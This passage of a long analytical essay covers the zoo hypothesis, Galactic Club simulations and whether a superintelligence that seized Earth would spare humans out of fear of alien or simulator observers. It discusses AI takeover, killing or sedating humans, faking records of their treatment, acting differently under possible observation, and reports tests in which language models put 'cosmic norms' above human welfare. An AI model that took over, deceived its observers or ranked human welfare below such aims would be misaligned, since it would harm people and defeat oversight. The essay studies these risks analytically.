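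The mistake seems to affect more than this one conversion. Two civilizations that arise 300 million years apart should have an H of more than 8 billion, whatever the distance between them, so values in the thousands don't fit the long gaps in the same simulations. If Forgan calculated H with light that was 300 times too slow, the signals in his simulations arrived late far more often than real ones would.

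At the true speed, a link can break only if the second civilization arises before light has had time to cover the distance from the first. In the toy model's ring, no two civilizations are more than 18 kiloparsecs apart, so they would have to arise within about 59,000 years of each other. The expected number of broken links is then roughly

N²τ / (2√π σ),

where N is the number of civilizations, τ is the average time light takes between two of them (about 33,000 years) and σ is the spread of their arrival times. With a spread of 1,500 million years, which Forgan used in three of his five versions, this gives the following results.

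| Civilizations | Expected broken links | Chance that the chain never breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | about 94 percent |
| 1,000 | 6 | about 0.2 percent |
| 10,000 | about 600 | practically zero |

The main result therefore still applies to a crowded galaxy. A chain of 10,000 civilizations would still break hundreds of times, although more than nine in ten links would hold. The result reverses for a galaxy with 100 civilizations, where the chain would usually stay unbroken. The result may well change in the same way for the sparse simulated galaxies, but someone would have to rerun the simulations to find out. The crowded ones would probably still have broken links because they have so many gaps of less than a million years.

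The correction helps Hair's argument most when the galaxy has few civilizations, but uniformity is already easier to believe in that case because there are few possible dissenters. When there are thousands of civilizations, the number of breaks grows with the square of the population.

A broken link may not matter much, however, because Forgan compares each civilization only with the one that arose just before it. A newcomer that has not yet heard from its immediate predecessor may have been within range of an older civilization's signals for a million years. If the founder kept transmitting, its signals would fill the whole ring within 59,000 years and reach every civilization that arose after that. Whether one culture could reach everybody would then depend mostly on how long civilizations last.

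### One club or several cliques

In his 2016 paper, which predicts rival cliques instead of a single Galactic Club, Forgan widened the ring to span 6 to 10 kiloparsecs and let each civilization die after a random lifetime. The first civilization to arise founds a group and becomes its leader. Every later civilization joins if the leader's signals can reach it in time and while both are alive. The earliest civilization left out then founds a second group, and the process repeats until every civilization belongs to a group. He ran each set of assumptions 30 times and counted the groups.

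With lifetimes of about 100,000 years, the outcome depended strongly on how close together in time civilizations arose. When arrival times were spread over a million years and there were more than 1,000 civilizations, they formed about three groups. When arrival times were spread over 100 million years, nearly every civilization was alone unless there were more than 300. Hair's argument works better with a wide spread, because it gives the founder a long head start. Forgan found the opposite because his founders die out after about 100,000 years, so a head start of 300 million years doesn't help them.

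Forgan gives three different figures for how long civilizations must last for a single club to form. In the results, which assume 500 civilizations, the average lifetime has to exceed about 250,000 years. The figure is much more than a million years in the conclusions and several million in the abstract. These might be compatible if 250,000 years is the minimum under the most favourable conditions, but Forgan doesn't explain the difference.

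Even with the narrowest spread, 500 civilizations would arise over about 6 million years, and a founder that lasted 250,000 years would be gone before most of them appeared. With a spread of a billion years, the founder would have to last for billions of years. This longest figure is the most plausible, because the billion-year spread is closer to the values in the 2011 model and Forgan considers it unlikely that so many civilizations would arise at nearly the same time. Gamma-ray bursts, powerful explosions that could sterilize many planets at once and so make life on them start over together, reach no more than a few kiloparsecs.

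He also compares the 250,000-year threshold with the age of our species, whose earliest known fossils were about 190,000 years old when he wrote. The comparison is misleading because a lifetime in his model begins when a civilization can communicate, which makes humanity little more than a century old.

Forgan also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilization could not unite the Galaxy. This is hard to accept as a general claim. Light crosses his ring in about 65,000 years, so a founder that never died would eventually be in touch with every civilization that arose later than that. He tested the idea by giving civilizations a low average lifetime with wide variation, so that a few happened to last much longer than the rest, which is different from giving the first civilization a very long life. But he is right that contact is not enough. A civilization can receive a rule and refuse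 to follow it, and punishing the refusal over such distances involves the same delays that weaken any Galactic Club.

### Agreement reached later

Forgan accepts that the cliques could come into contact after they form and agree on a common rule by political means. There has been plenty of time for this, since a message and its reply can cross the Galaxy in about 200,000 years and a billion years would allow 5,000 rounds of negotiation. Stars also drift, which would gradually mix the members of different cliques.

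A clique that takes contact rules seriously may still drop them over time, as new members join or as hard times make an untouched planet more attractive. Cliques might also agree to follow different rules, which would leave a neighbouring one free to contact Earth whenever it liked. Forgan argues that only a few of the possible outcomes of such negotiations would produce a zoo. If a single rule did prevail, he thinks some cliques would most likely have imposed it on others.

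The union would also have to form early. Earth has been habitable for about 4 billion years, and a union formed a million years ago would not explain why nobody settled here before then. Supporters of the idea have to assume either that the first clique to reach our region already favoured restraint or that Earth happened to go unsettled until the union's rule applied here.

Civilizations might all arrive at restraint without negotiating. Those that expand recklessly may destroy themselves, so that only the careful ones last long enough to reach us. But a civilization can be careful about its own survival without leaving others alone. It might prefer to occupy every useful planet before a rival could.

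### One owner

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, offers a reply that doesn't require civilizations to agree about Earth. He imagines probes that travel at 1 percent of the speed of light and use local materials to build copies of themselves. A probe takes 10,000 years to reach a star 100 light years away, and the factory it builds there takes another 1,000 years to send out the next generation. So the frontier advances at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the Galaxy in about 10 million years.

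The outcome depends on how often civilizations arise and how long they or their probes stay active. If civilizations arise more than 10 million years apart, and the explorers last at least as long as that interval, the first can finish exploring before it has a rival. It would then know about all later civilizations from the beginning and could control them. If civilizations arise more often and the probes last long enough, several zones can fill the Galaxy. With one new civilization every million years, the probes would have to last about 4.6 million years, according to Barlow's formula.

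Civilizations whose probes met could let them mingle, agree on borders or go to war. Barlow thinks mingling is unlikely because we would then expect to see many probes in the Solar System. He also sees signs that no all-out war has taken place, since a civilization fighting one would have mined the Solar System and the clouds of gas and dust in which stars form, and both are still here. The remaining possibility is that they agreed on borders. Whether one civilization rules the Galaxy or several divide it, Earth lies in the territory of only one, and only that civilization has to want us left alone.

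This is the best reply to the objection, because the owner doesn't have to persuade anybody that Earth is worth preserving. Others only have to respect the owner's territory, which they may do for reasons unrelated to us. The owner can also enforce its border locally. A foreign probe arriving at 1 percent of the speed of light would have to brake hard for a long time, so the owner would see it coming and could disable it before it built anything.

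The owner would still have to keep its own policy for billions of years, and Hart's example of the Vegans shows how hard that would be even for one species. Machines might keep to a policy more reliably. In one of Barlow's versions, a probe that finds a planet with complex life reports home, then leaves the planet alone while it waits for orders. If its makers died out and no orders ever came, the probe would never disturb the planet. But it wouldn't keep anyone else out either, so a lasting zoo would need machines with orders to guard it.

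Territorial borders do little to stop radio signals. A civilization in the next territory could beam a message at Earth, and the civilization that owns our region would have to block it or persuade the neighbour to keep quiet. Ownership therefore explains the absence of alien settlers here better than the absence of alien signals.

The science fiction writer James Cambias doubts that the zoo's owner could remain hidden. According to Centauri Dreams, he argues that a civilization capable of running a zoo must give off heat, radio waves and laser light that we will eventually notice. It also has to warn other travellers to stay away, and shooting at their ships is a clumsy way to do so and could start a war. These are strong objections to a galaxy full of active zookeepers, but weaker ones to a few quiet machines in the outer Solar System, which could send their warnings in narrow beams pointed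 away from us.

### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch ruled out other explanations before concluding that alien civilizations are either concealing themselves or extremely rare. Centauri Dreams answers the claim that interstellar travel is impossible by noting that a wave of explorers moving no faster than the Voyager probes could cross the Galaxy in a fraction of its age. The suggestion that civilizations die young works only if all of them do. Settlement might also leave large empty regions, with us in one of them. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch accept that this is mathematically possible but find it implausible that nobody came during the 4 billion years in question.

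The objection that these explanations require every civilization to behave alike also applies to the zoo hypothesis, but less strongly, because a civilization that guards a planet can stop others from visiting it. One that stays at home or destroys itself does nothing to stop the others from travelling. The zoo hypothesis can therefore survive some dissent if the keepers are strong enough and arrived first.

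Crawford does not think this is enough. He doubts that every civilization would keep to the same rule, which is the main reason he leans towards the view that technological civilizations are rare. He concludes that at least one of the biological steps towards technology must be very improbable, whether that is the origin of life, complex cells, intelligence or technology itself.

His conclusion follows if there have been many independent civilizations, but it is weaker if there have been only a few. If there is only one other civilization in the Galaxy, its motives don't have to match anyone else's, and if there are five, an early one could plausibly impose its rule on the rest. Wright and colleagues object that defending an explanation this way concedes that intelligent life is rare. That is true, but even one old civilization would matter if it controlled the Solar System. The guess on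 Centauri Dreams is that the Galaxy contains between one and ten technological species. The zoo hypothesis is most credible in a galaxy like that, although its supporters usually use it to explain how a crowded galaxy could look empty.

### Looking for the keepers

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch hope that humans may be able to decide between their two possibilities within the next half-century. Ćirković is less hopeful, because he says the zoo hypothesis makes no real testable predictions if the keepers are as far ahead of us as the ages of planets suggest. Some writers have proposed a "leaky" quarantine that lets the occasional UFO through, which would give us something to look for, but Ćirković considers this clearly problematic. Crawford adds that nobody has produced persuasive evidence, or even a logical reason, to connect unexplained sightings with aliens.

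One possible test is to search the Solar System for probes. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, calculate how confident we can be that a region contains none. They start from even odds and let *s* be the fraction of the region searched closely enough to spot an object 1 to 10 metres across. If the search has found nothing, the probability that the region contains no probes is 1 / (2 − *s*). This gives at least 75 percent for the Earth, where they put *s* at 0.7 or more, and up to about 65 percent for the Moon. For the asteroid belt, where *s* is at most 0.001, the probability stays almost exactly at the initial 50 percent.

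Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu's "testable zoo hypothesis" leaves out the most important part of Ball's hypothesis, which is that the keepers deliberately hide. They consider only probes that nobody has tried to hide. They place deliberate concealment under an "untestable" version, which they compare to a faith and set aside. Finding no probes in the asteroid belt would rule out visitors who didn't bother to hide, but not the keepers Ball proposed.

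Crawford suggests looking for alien space debris, which even careful keepers might be unable to hide. Humans have filled the Earth's surroundings with debris after only 70 years in space. A civilization that mined asteroids would make far more, and starlight would push the smallest specks into interstellar space. Some of these "Arkhipov particles", named after the researcher who proposed searching for alien debris in the 1990s, could have drifted into the Solar System and settled in the Moon's soil. Keepers could stop a ship much more easily than a cloud of dust grains, each a thousandth of a millimetre across. The dust could also be older than the Solar System, so the search could succeed even if the civilization that made the dust had died out.

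Finding many such particles, from many sources, would show that spacefaring civilizations had been common, so rarity could not explain why none of them settled here. It would not prove that we live in a zoo, since a civilization can shed dust without knowing that Earth exists. Finding none in a thorough search would favour rarity, though less strongly, because nobody knows how much dust to expect.

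Crawford notes that keepers would find it hard to hide the biospheres from which they evolved. If telescopes found rich biospheres everywhere but no technology, we might suspect that keepers were hiding it. The absence could also mean that life seldom develops technology, and Crawford thinks we might have to send probes to those planets to find out.

In *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis*, de Magalhães suggests using ordinary radio and television stations to invite whoever is watching us to reply. An earlier project, led by Allen Tough, put an invitation on a website, which assumed that aliens could use the internet. Broadcasts have the advantage that spacecraft have already detected them from space. De Magalhães would repeat the message on many stations and in several languages, preferably at high frequencies that escape the atmosphere easily, and ask for an answer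 on the same channels. He considers the plan safe because anyone watching us already knows where we are.

He would also ask for help. The keepers could no longer say that humans had never asked for any, and if they ignored the message and later revealed themselves, they would have to explain why they hadn't helped. Their position would be closer to that of the keepers of a human reserve, whose inhabitants can ask for medicine.

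A reply would settle the matter, but silence could mean that nobody is there, that the watchers missed the message, or that they heard it and kept to their rule. Suppose we give a zoo with a single keeper a 10 percent chance of existing, and the keeper a 1 percent chance of answering if it does. Silence would lower the probability of the zoo only to 9.9 percent. If the zoo instead had 1,000 keepers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of answering, silence would lower it to about 1 in 200,000.

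## The case that a digital civilization would spare humans as a precaution

Humans cannot rule out that somebody is secretly watching the Earth, and a superintelligence that took control here might not be able to either. The preserve-progenitors argument is based on that uncertainty ("progenitors" means the species that built the superintelligence). Even a superintelligence that cared nothing for humans and had no moral objection to killing them would not know who else exists, where they are or how they think. It might one day meet aliens, or machines that aliens built, and they might want to know what it did to its makers before they decide whether to trade with it, avoid it or attack it. Killing us would be irreversible, and keeping us alive would use very little of its resources, so it might spare us as a precaution.

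A superintelligence could have reason to spare humans if it thought observers might exist, even if none did. It would have particular reason to worry about an alien superintelligence that had stayed loyal to its own makers and disapproved of machines that had killed theirs. But it would also have to expect observers to care how it had treated humans, and to think better of it for sparing them.

Other selfish reasons for restraint require no observers. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies economic ideas about why powerful rulers hold back, including the idea that a ruler who expects to collect taxes for many years gains by leaving people enough to stay productive. Thompson uses a simple model to find that, under "surprisingly weak conditions", a superintelligence bent on acquiring wealth would refrain from taking everything. But the tax collector's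 reason for restraint lasts only while people produce something worth taking. A superintelligence that kept humans as evidence of its good character would still have a reason to keep them after they stopped being economically useful.

### Aliens it might meet

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when such a meeting might happen. It models "grabby" aliens, who expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they run into one another. The model assumes that no civilization like ours can arise inside their borders and see no sign of them, which rules out the zoo hypothesis.

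The model addresses the puzzle of why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. It assumes that a planet must pass through *n* improbable steps, such as the origin of life, before it can produce a civilization, and that each step would usually take far longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all the steps within time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Many small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should arise on their planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

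Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. Earth can support complex life for a total of about 5.4 billion years, and in their model *n* hard steps divide that time, on average, into *n* + 1 equal parts. The estimate is about four steps if one part is taken to be the 1.1 billion years that remain, and about twelve if it is the 0.4 billion years that life took to appear. They use six as a cautious middle estimate.

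Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so observers can see an empty sky only before then. To estimate how often such civilizations arise, they treat today as a typical date for one to begin, since our descendants might become grabby. They infer the speed of expansion from the absence of visibly altered regions in the sky. We would see slow expanders long before they reached us, but those moving at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light would arrive soon after their light did.

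On these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the volume of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A superintelligence that believed this and planned to expand and survive would expect to meet other civilizations.

A digital civilization would also have to be extremely patient to care now about a meeting 200 million years away. If it discounted the future at only 0.001 percent a year, a reward that distant would be worth practically nothing to it. At one billionth a year, the reward would keep about 82 percent of its value. A machine with a fixed goal might not discount the future at all, but if it expected rivals or accidents to destroy it within a million years, it would have no reason to prepare for the meeting.

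Grabby aliens are also unlikely to judge a digital civilization by how it treated humans. A civilization that has taken over a million galaxies may not think less of a newcomer for taking over a planet. Hanson and colleagues allow that such aliens might let other civilizations arise within their borders, so they need not be merciless, but the model gives them no reason to ask what happened to humans.

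Kinder or more curious observers may be closer. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion must be visible. Machines could spread while leaving only weak traces, so an empty-looking sky is poor evidence that nobody is expanding. A superintelligence that took this seriously could not assume that 200 million years would pass before anyone saw what it had done.

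### Simulators

A superintelligence might also suspect that it was living in a simulation. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom (2003) argues that at least one of three things is true: species like ours very probably go extinct before they can run detailed simulations of their ancestors, civilizations that can run them almost never run many, or we are almost certainly living in one.

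Suppose only one civilization in a thousand ever runs such simulations, but each one that does runs a million, each with as many people as the civilization's real history. There would then be about a thousand simulated histories for every real one. Someone with no other evidence about which kind they were in should be about 99.9 percent sure of being simulated.

In *The Simulation Argument*, a later restatement, Bostrom (2009) describes the second possibility as a convergence in which almost all technologically mature civilizations lose interest in simulating their ancestors. Reasons to doubt that every alien civilization would obey the rule of a zoo are also reasons to doubt this convergence, because a few enthusiasts could create most of the people who ever live. Even if this convergence is unlikely, civilizations like ours may usually die out before reaching technological maturity. In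 *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom calls the argument basically sound but says it does not show which of the three possibilities is true.

Simulators would already be watching, so they could judge the superintelligence immediately. It might also take the possibility that it is in a simulation more seriously than we do, because developers routinely test AI systems in artificial environments. If someone had created our world to find out how a new superintelligence treats weaker beings, killing humans could be a serious mistake.

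It is much harder to say what simulators would want. They might reward mercy, select the most ruthless program for some unpleasant job, or only record what happens. Bostrom mentions that a simulation could be set to run until somebody builds a superintelligence. If ours were set that way, it would stop whether or not the superintelligence was kind.

### How small a chance would be enough

Let *p* be the chance that observers will reward the superintelligence for sparing humans, and *q* the chance that they will punish it for doing so. (Rewarding ruthlessness counts as punishing mercy.) Let *S* be the stake, meaning how much the reward or punishment is worth, and *C* the cost of sparing us. If it cares only about the expected result, sparing us pays when

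(*p* − *q*) × *S* > *C*.

Sparing humans might take very little. Eliezer Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving us our sunlight would take about half a billionth of the Sun's output. If *C* is one billionth of *S*, then *p* has to exceed *q* by only one in a billion, and a net chance of one in a million would be a thousand times that threshold. Even if observers could affect only 1 percent of what the superintelligence would ever own, while *C* stayed at a billionth of the whole, a net chance of one in ten million would be enough.

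A small chance of reward justifies sparing humans only if observers are more likely to reward restraint than ruthlessness. If the two are equally likely, *p* − *q* is zero and sparing us isn't worth even the smallest sacrifice. If observers are slightly more likely to reward ruthlessness, the superintelligence should deliberately kill us. Suppose it puts *p* at 10 in 10,000. If *q* is 9 in 10,000, it has 100,000 times as much reason as it needs to spare us, but if *q* is 11 in 10,000, it has an equally strong reason to destroy us. Nobody on Earth can estimate the preferences of unknown aliens that precisely. Critics raise the same problem with Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, when they point out that some other god might punish believers.

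*p* may be larger than this, because neighbours have to live beside the superintelligence, and most of them would rather it did not destroy whatever is weaker than itself. Korhonen argued that an unprovoked attack shows witnesses that the attacker is dangerous. Even a predatory neighbour would probably not want another predator nearby. This argument is fairly persuasive for aliens, who have to live near the superintelligence, but it does not work for simulators, because nothing inside the simulation can threaten them.

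Killing us is irreversible, which gives the superintelligence another reason to wait, even if *p* and *q* are equal. Suppose that observers will reward either restraint or ruthlessness, with equal probability, and that the superintelligence has a chance *r* of learning which before they judge it. If it kills us at once, its chance of the reward is one half. If it waits, it can still kill us later, so its chance rises to (1 + *r*)/2. If the reward is worth *S* and the superintelligence loses *C* by waiting, the net gain from waiting is *rS*/2 − *C*. When *C* is a billionth of *S*, waiting is worthwhile if *r* is more than two in a billion. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* makes the same general point, advising a machine against irreversible changes because it may regret them.

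This is a better argument than the bare inequality, but it would protect humans only temporarily. If the superintelligence learned that observers preferred ruthlessness, it would kill us then, and if it became sure that there were no observers, it would have no more reason to wait. It could also preserve the option of recreating us without keeping us alive, by storing genomes and brain scans. That would suffice unless observers cared about what happened to the original people.

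### Observers it will never meet

Some observers may be too far away to ever affect the superintelligence. Whether it should take them into account depends on its decision theory, a theory of what makes a choice rational. The three main decision theories don't all lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time shows you two boxes. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both.

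Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects. It recommends taking both boxes, because the predictor has already filled them and taking both makes you $1,000 richer whatever he did. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it. It recommends taking one box, because people who take one receive $990,000 on average and people who take both receive $11,000. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box. Under this theory, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you.

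Evidential and functional decision theory give different answers to Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who can read your intentions will save you only if you are going to pay him once you reach town. When you get there, paying no longer causes anything good, and it isn't evidence of anything good either, because you already know you are safe. Under causal and evidential decision theory, you should therefore keep the money. Under functional decision theory, you should pay, because the driver would have left behind anyone whose decision procedure was to refuse.

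Turchin bases an argument for benevolence on Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a driver rescues a stranded traveler only if he predicts that the traveler will pay him afterward. Humans are in the driver's position if they create a superintelligence only because they expect it to treat them well, and it should then do so even after they have lost all power over it. But the driver can read the traveler's intentions, while humans may badly misjudge what they are building. If they would have mistakenly switched on the machine even if it were not going to treat them well, functional decision theory gives it no reason to do so.

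Causal decision theory is enough to justify sparing humans for the sake of aliens the superintelligence may meet, or simulators who may switch it off. Sparing humans might cause them to treat it better, so a causal reasoner would spare us if the expected gain were greater than the expected loss. It would stop sparing us once it was sure that no observer could find out or do anything about it.

An evidential reasoner could also consider civilizations beyond its reach. In a very large universe, other superintelligences may be thinking about the same problem in nearly the same way, so its decision to spare its makers would be evidence that they were sparing theirs. It might take this as a sign that the universe is cooperative and that it will do well. But it might also reason that survivors tend to be ruthless, so finding itself merciful would be bad news. A functional reasoner avoids this second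 argument and chooses a policy for every machine that reasons as it does.

Both still need a reason to want that policy, because a superintelligence that cares nothing for its own makers gains nothing when a distant one spares a different species. An exchange could supply the reason. Some distant superintelligences may be benevolent and want weak species everywhere to live. They might devote a little of their own territory to the goals of indifferent machines if those machines spared their makers. Neither side could send an offer or check that the other had followed through. Each would do its part because it took its own choice as evidence of what the others were choosing. This is called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

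If our superintelligence used a billionth of its resources to spare humans and benevolent strangers gave it a millionth of theirs in return, it would gain much more than it gave up. But our superintelligence would be deciding whether to let its makers live, while the strangers would be deciding how much to devote to another civilization's goals, so neither choice may be good evidence about the other. The strangers would also have other uses for those resources, such as bargaining for better behaviour from any rogue machine that might escape on their own planet.

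### The cosmic host

A precaution makes sense only if the observers want something in particular. Bostrom gives a possible reason why they might in his 2024 paper, the one with the example of the parents and the serum. He thinks there is probably a cosmic host, meaning one or more beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members might be galactic civilizations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He thinks it likely because there are several independent ways it could exist. We might live in a simulation, the universe might be infinite, there might be many universes, or humans might create a member of the host.

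Bostrom suggests that the host may have cosmic norms, rules of conduct that its members would expect one another and newcomers to follow. Members could develop these norms through contact, as human societies do, or without ever meeting, if each predicted what the others would do and acted accordingly. Advanced societies shaped by similar pressures might also come to hold similar values. Even enemies might favour a rule, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop. Bostrom admits that the host's members might instead pursue conflicting aims.

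He argues that newcomers would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, because the host could affect their interests. He thinks they would also have moral reasons. For example, someone who shares a sleeping compartment with passengers who all want the window open may have a moral duty to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. He therefore thinks we have reason to make any superintelligence we build "a good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with the host and respects its norms.

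A human reserve would follow from this only if several further assumptions held. The host would have to exist, and its members would have to reason similarly enough to predict one another, care about places they don't control, and agree on norms. A superintelligence on Earth would have to work out those norms without hearing from any of the members, and have sufficient reason to obey them. Finally, the norms would have to protect species like ours.

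If each of these seven assumptions had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be 1 in 128. That is nearly 8 million times the one in a billion that the precaution requires, so the number of assumptions does not defeat the argument. But the norms might require the superintelligence to do something else with us, and then the same arithmetic would give it a reason not to spare us.

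Bostrom does not claim that cosmic norms would protect humans. He warns that focusing exclusively on the welfare of our own species may be "objectionable and unwise", and imagines, as an extreme case, a superintelligence so closely aligned with the host that it would shut itself down if it thought the host would prefer that. Such a machine would presumably also give up humans if it thought the host would prefer that. Bostrom also suggests that the host might care most about whether a new superintelligence is cooperative and has goals that are easy to satisfy. He says human goals seem to be easy to satisfy, since we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. A host with these priorities might care more about how many galaxies a new superintelligence claimed than about how it treated the people on one planet.

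A better reason to expect protective norms is that almost any civilization might one day meet a stronger one. A civilization that doesn't know whether it will be the stronger or the weaker party has reason to favour a rule that the strong spare the weak. But that rule might apply only between civilizations, with the superintelligence representing Earth, and so might not protect humans from the superintelligence. Similarly, human governments long agreed not to attack one another while leaving each free to treat its own subjects as it liked.

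Bostrom warns that the host might examine how a newcomer reached its decision as well as the decision itself, and might hold a hard maximizing approach against the newcomer. This creates a problem for the whole strategy, since a superintelligence that kept humans alive only because it expected to gain more than it lost might get no credit for it.

### Whether sparing humans would impress anyone

Observers might consider humans too insignificant to care about. People have rarely asked how a foreign country treats its honey bees before signing a treaty with it, though they have sometimes objected to the treatment of larger animals. Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over Antarctic whaling in 2010 and suspended live cattle exports to Indonesia in 2011 because of cruelty in abattoirs there. It remained on good terms with both countries, which suggests that concern for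 weaker creatures can be real and still have little influence on relations between powerful groups. This lowers *p* a great deal, but with a threshold of one in a billion, even observers who cared only slightly could make the precaution worthwhile.

The superintelligence might have more reason to see humans as dangerous. Humans built one superintelligence and might build another, or they might side with an alien rival. Preventing that would increase the resources needed to keep them alive, though probably not prohibitively. The superintelligence could reduce the danger by denying people computers, weapons and any say in how they lived.

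Sparing humans would take few resources, which makes the precaution attractive but also makes it a weak signal of trustworthiness. Suppose observers think a new digital civilization is equally likely to be trustworthy or ruthless. All the trustworthy ones spare their makers, and because doing so takes so little, 99 percent of the ruthless ones do too. Finding the makers alive would raise the observers' confidence that the civilization is trustworthy from 50 percent to about 50.3 percent, while finding them dead would prove it ruthless. Sparing us would therefore earn little trust, but it could still be worthwhile if observers punish civilizations that kill their makers and don't just reward those that are kind.

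A superintelligence that wanted to be admired would have to give up more. If it gave humans 0.01 percent of everything, the share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, observers might learn something about its character. But even if everything it had were at stake, the net chance needed to justify giving that much would rise from one in a billion to one in ten thousand.

The superintelligence might also fake the evidence that it had treated humans well. Observers from a distant star might not know what a contented human looked like, and the superintelligence could alter people's brains so that they always smiled. It could even kill everyone and fabricate a convincing record of their happy lives. If observers expected this, they might not bother to ask for evidence, and this reason for sparing us would disappear.

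But a digital civilization would gain little by lying about whether it had spared humans. If keeping humans alive takes a billionth of the resources at stake, faking their survival can save no more than that. A liar that would lose everything if caught should therefore be honest whenever the chance of discovery is above one in a billion. It could hardly be that confident of deceiving a civilization that might be far older than itself. It could also invite inspectors or leave durable records as evidence. This is a good reply to the idea that it would kill us and lie, but a weaker one to the idea that it would alter our brains, because docile people might be safer to keep as well as need fewer resources.

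Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that superintelligences may not need such indirect evidence, because they could inspect one another's minds. They could redesign themselves so that others could verify their intentions, or two of them could jointly build a third machine that both trusted. If an alien could confirm that our superintelligence would keep its agreements, the alien might not care how our superintelligence had treated humans.

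But a superintelligence that opened its mind to a stranger for inspection would reveal its abilities and weaknesses, and a more advanced stranger might show it a false mind in return. Until both sides found a safe method, it could offer its makers' survival as useful evidence without exposing its mind. Inspection would also make it much harder to fake good treatment of humans, since the stranger could look at the superintelligence's memories of what it had done to us. Inspection would therefore remove the reason to spare humans if observers only wanted a reliable partner, but strengthen that reason if they cared about the humans themselves.

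This argument assumes that the superintelligence considers distant observers before it does anything irreversible. A less reflective machine might kill us, or give someone else the means to do so, and consider the observers only afterward. Even a machine that considered them in time might do only what it imagined they would demand. If it imagined that they cared only whether its makers were alive, it might keep people at bare subsistence, without freedom or any influence over their future.

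### Tests of language models

In early 2026, a series of experiments tested whether language models would defer to cosmic norms if their instructions told them to take the cosmic host seriously. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* reports the results. The experiments started from 37 clauses based on an early version of the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its models' behaviour. Six simulated delegates proposed changes to every clause. Five represented human schools of ethics, such as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the norms of a cosmic host, according to the project's web page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. A language model combined their proposals into two constitutions, one assuming a 10 percent chance that the host exists and the other a 90 percent chance.

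The models then faced 30 scenarios that other language models had written, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. Most answered every scenario three times without a constitution and three times with each constitution they were given.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose cosmic norms 18 percent of the time. The figures were 3 to 7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus models and 0 to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT models. The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini's figure to 35 percent, while the 10 percent constitution lowered it by 15 points. GPT-5.1 chose cosmic norms less often under the 90 percent constitution. Three Claude models responded to it quite differently from one another, as this table of changes in percentage points shows.

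| Model | Human welfare | Reducing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

These are small samples. Thirty scenarios answered three times give 90 answers, so a change of 3 points is a difference of about three answers. Even Gemini's rise of 17 points could be partly luck, because a model's three answers to the same scenario may largely repeat each other.

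Gemini 3 Pro moved further, by 25 points, and its successor, Gemini 3.1, moved by 26, under a constitution that did not mention aliens or simulations. Under this version, models were supposed to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere adopted them, which is close to functional decision theory. The results suggest that the models were responding to the reasoning and not just to mentions of aliens, but this constitution also left out a strict rule about preventing suffering, which may explain part of the difference.

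The experiments also used questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, which resemble Newcomb's problem. With the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory, Opus 4.5's moved 12 and GPT-5.1's moved 6. Opus 4.5 came to favour evidential decision theory somewhat more, but did not become much more willing to follow cosmic norms. One version of OLMo, an openly available model, moved the other way, and another mostly gave confused answers.

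When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the cosmic host, the one told to be more sympathetic to the idea had largely given it up by the twenty-fourth turn. Gemini 3 Pro, in a discussion with two other models, twice claimed that the 10 percent constitution expressed 90 percent confidence, and the others corrected it by quoting the text. Systems that make such mistakes are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would reason. The models were also following prompt instructions, which may affect their reasoning much less than training would.

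Each scenario in the study set cosmic norms against human welfare, so a model that followed the norms more often was choosing something else over human welfare more often. That result is not evidence that the model would spare humans as a precaution.

One scenario, called the Empathy Engine, came closer to the idea that mistreating the weak would alarm potential partners. It offered models the benefits of cosmic coordination, but only if trillions of simulated beings suffered intensely. Several models that had chosen coordination without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when given the 90 percent constitution, usually citing its strict rule against severe harm. A version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 that reasons before answering gave another reason, arguing that if similar agents everywhere accepted such suffering, they would destroy the basis for cooperating with one another.

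## The case that a digital civilization would not keep a human reserve

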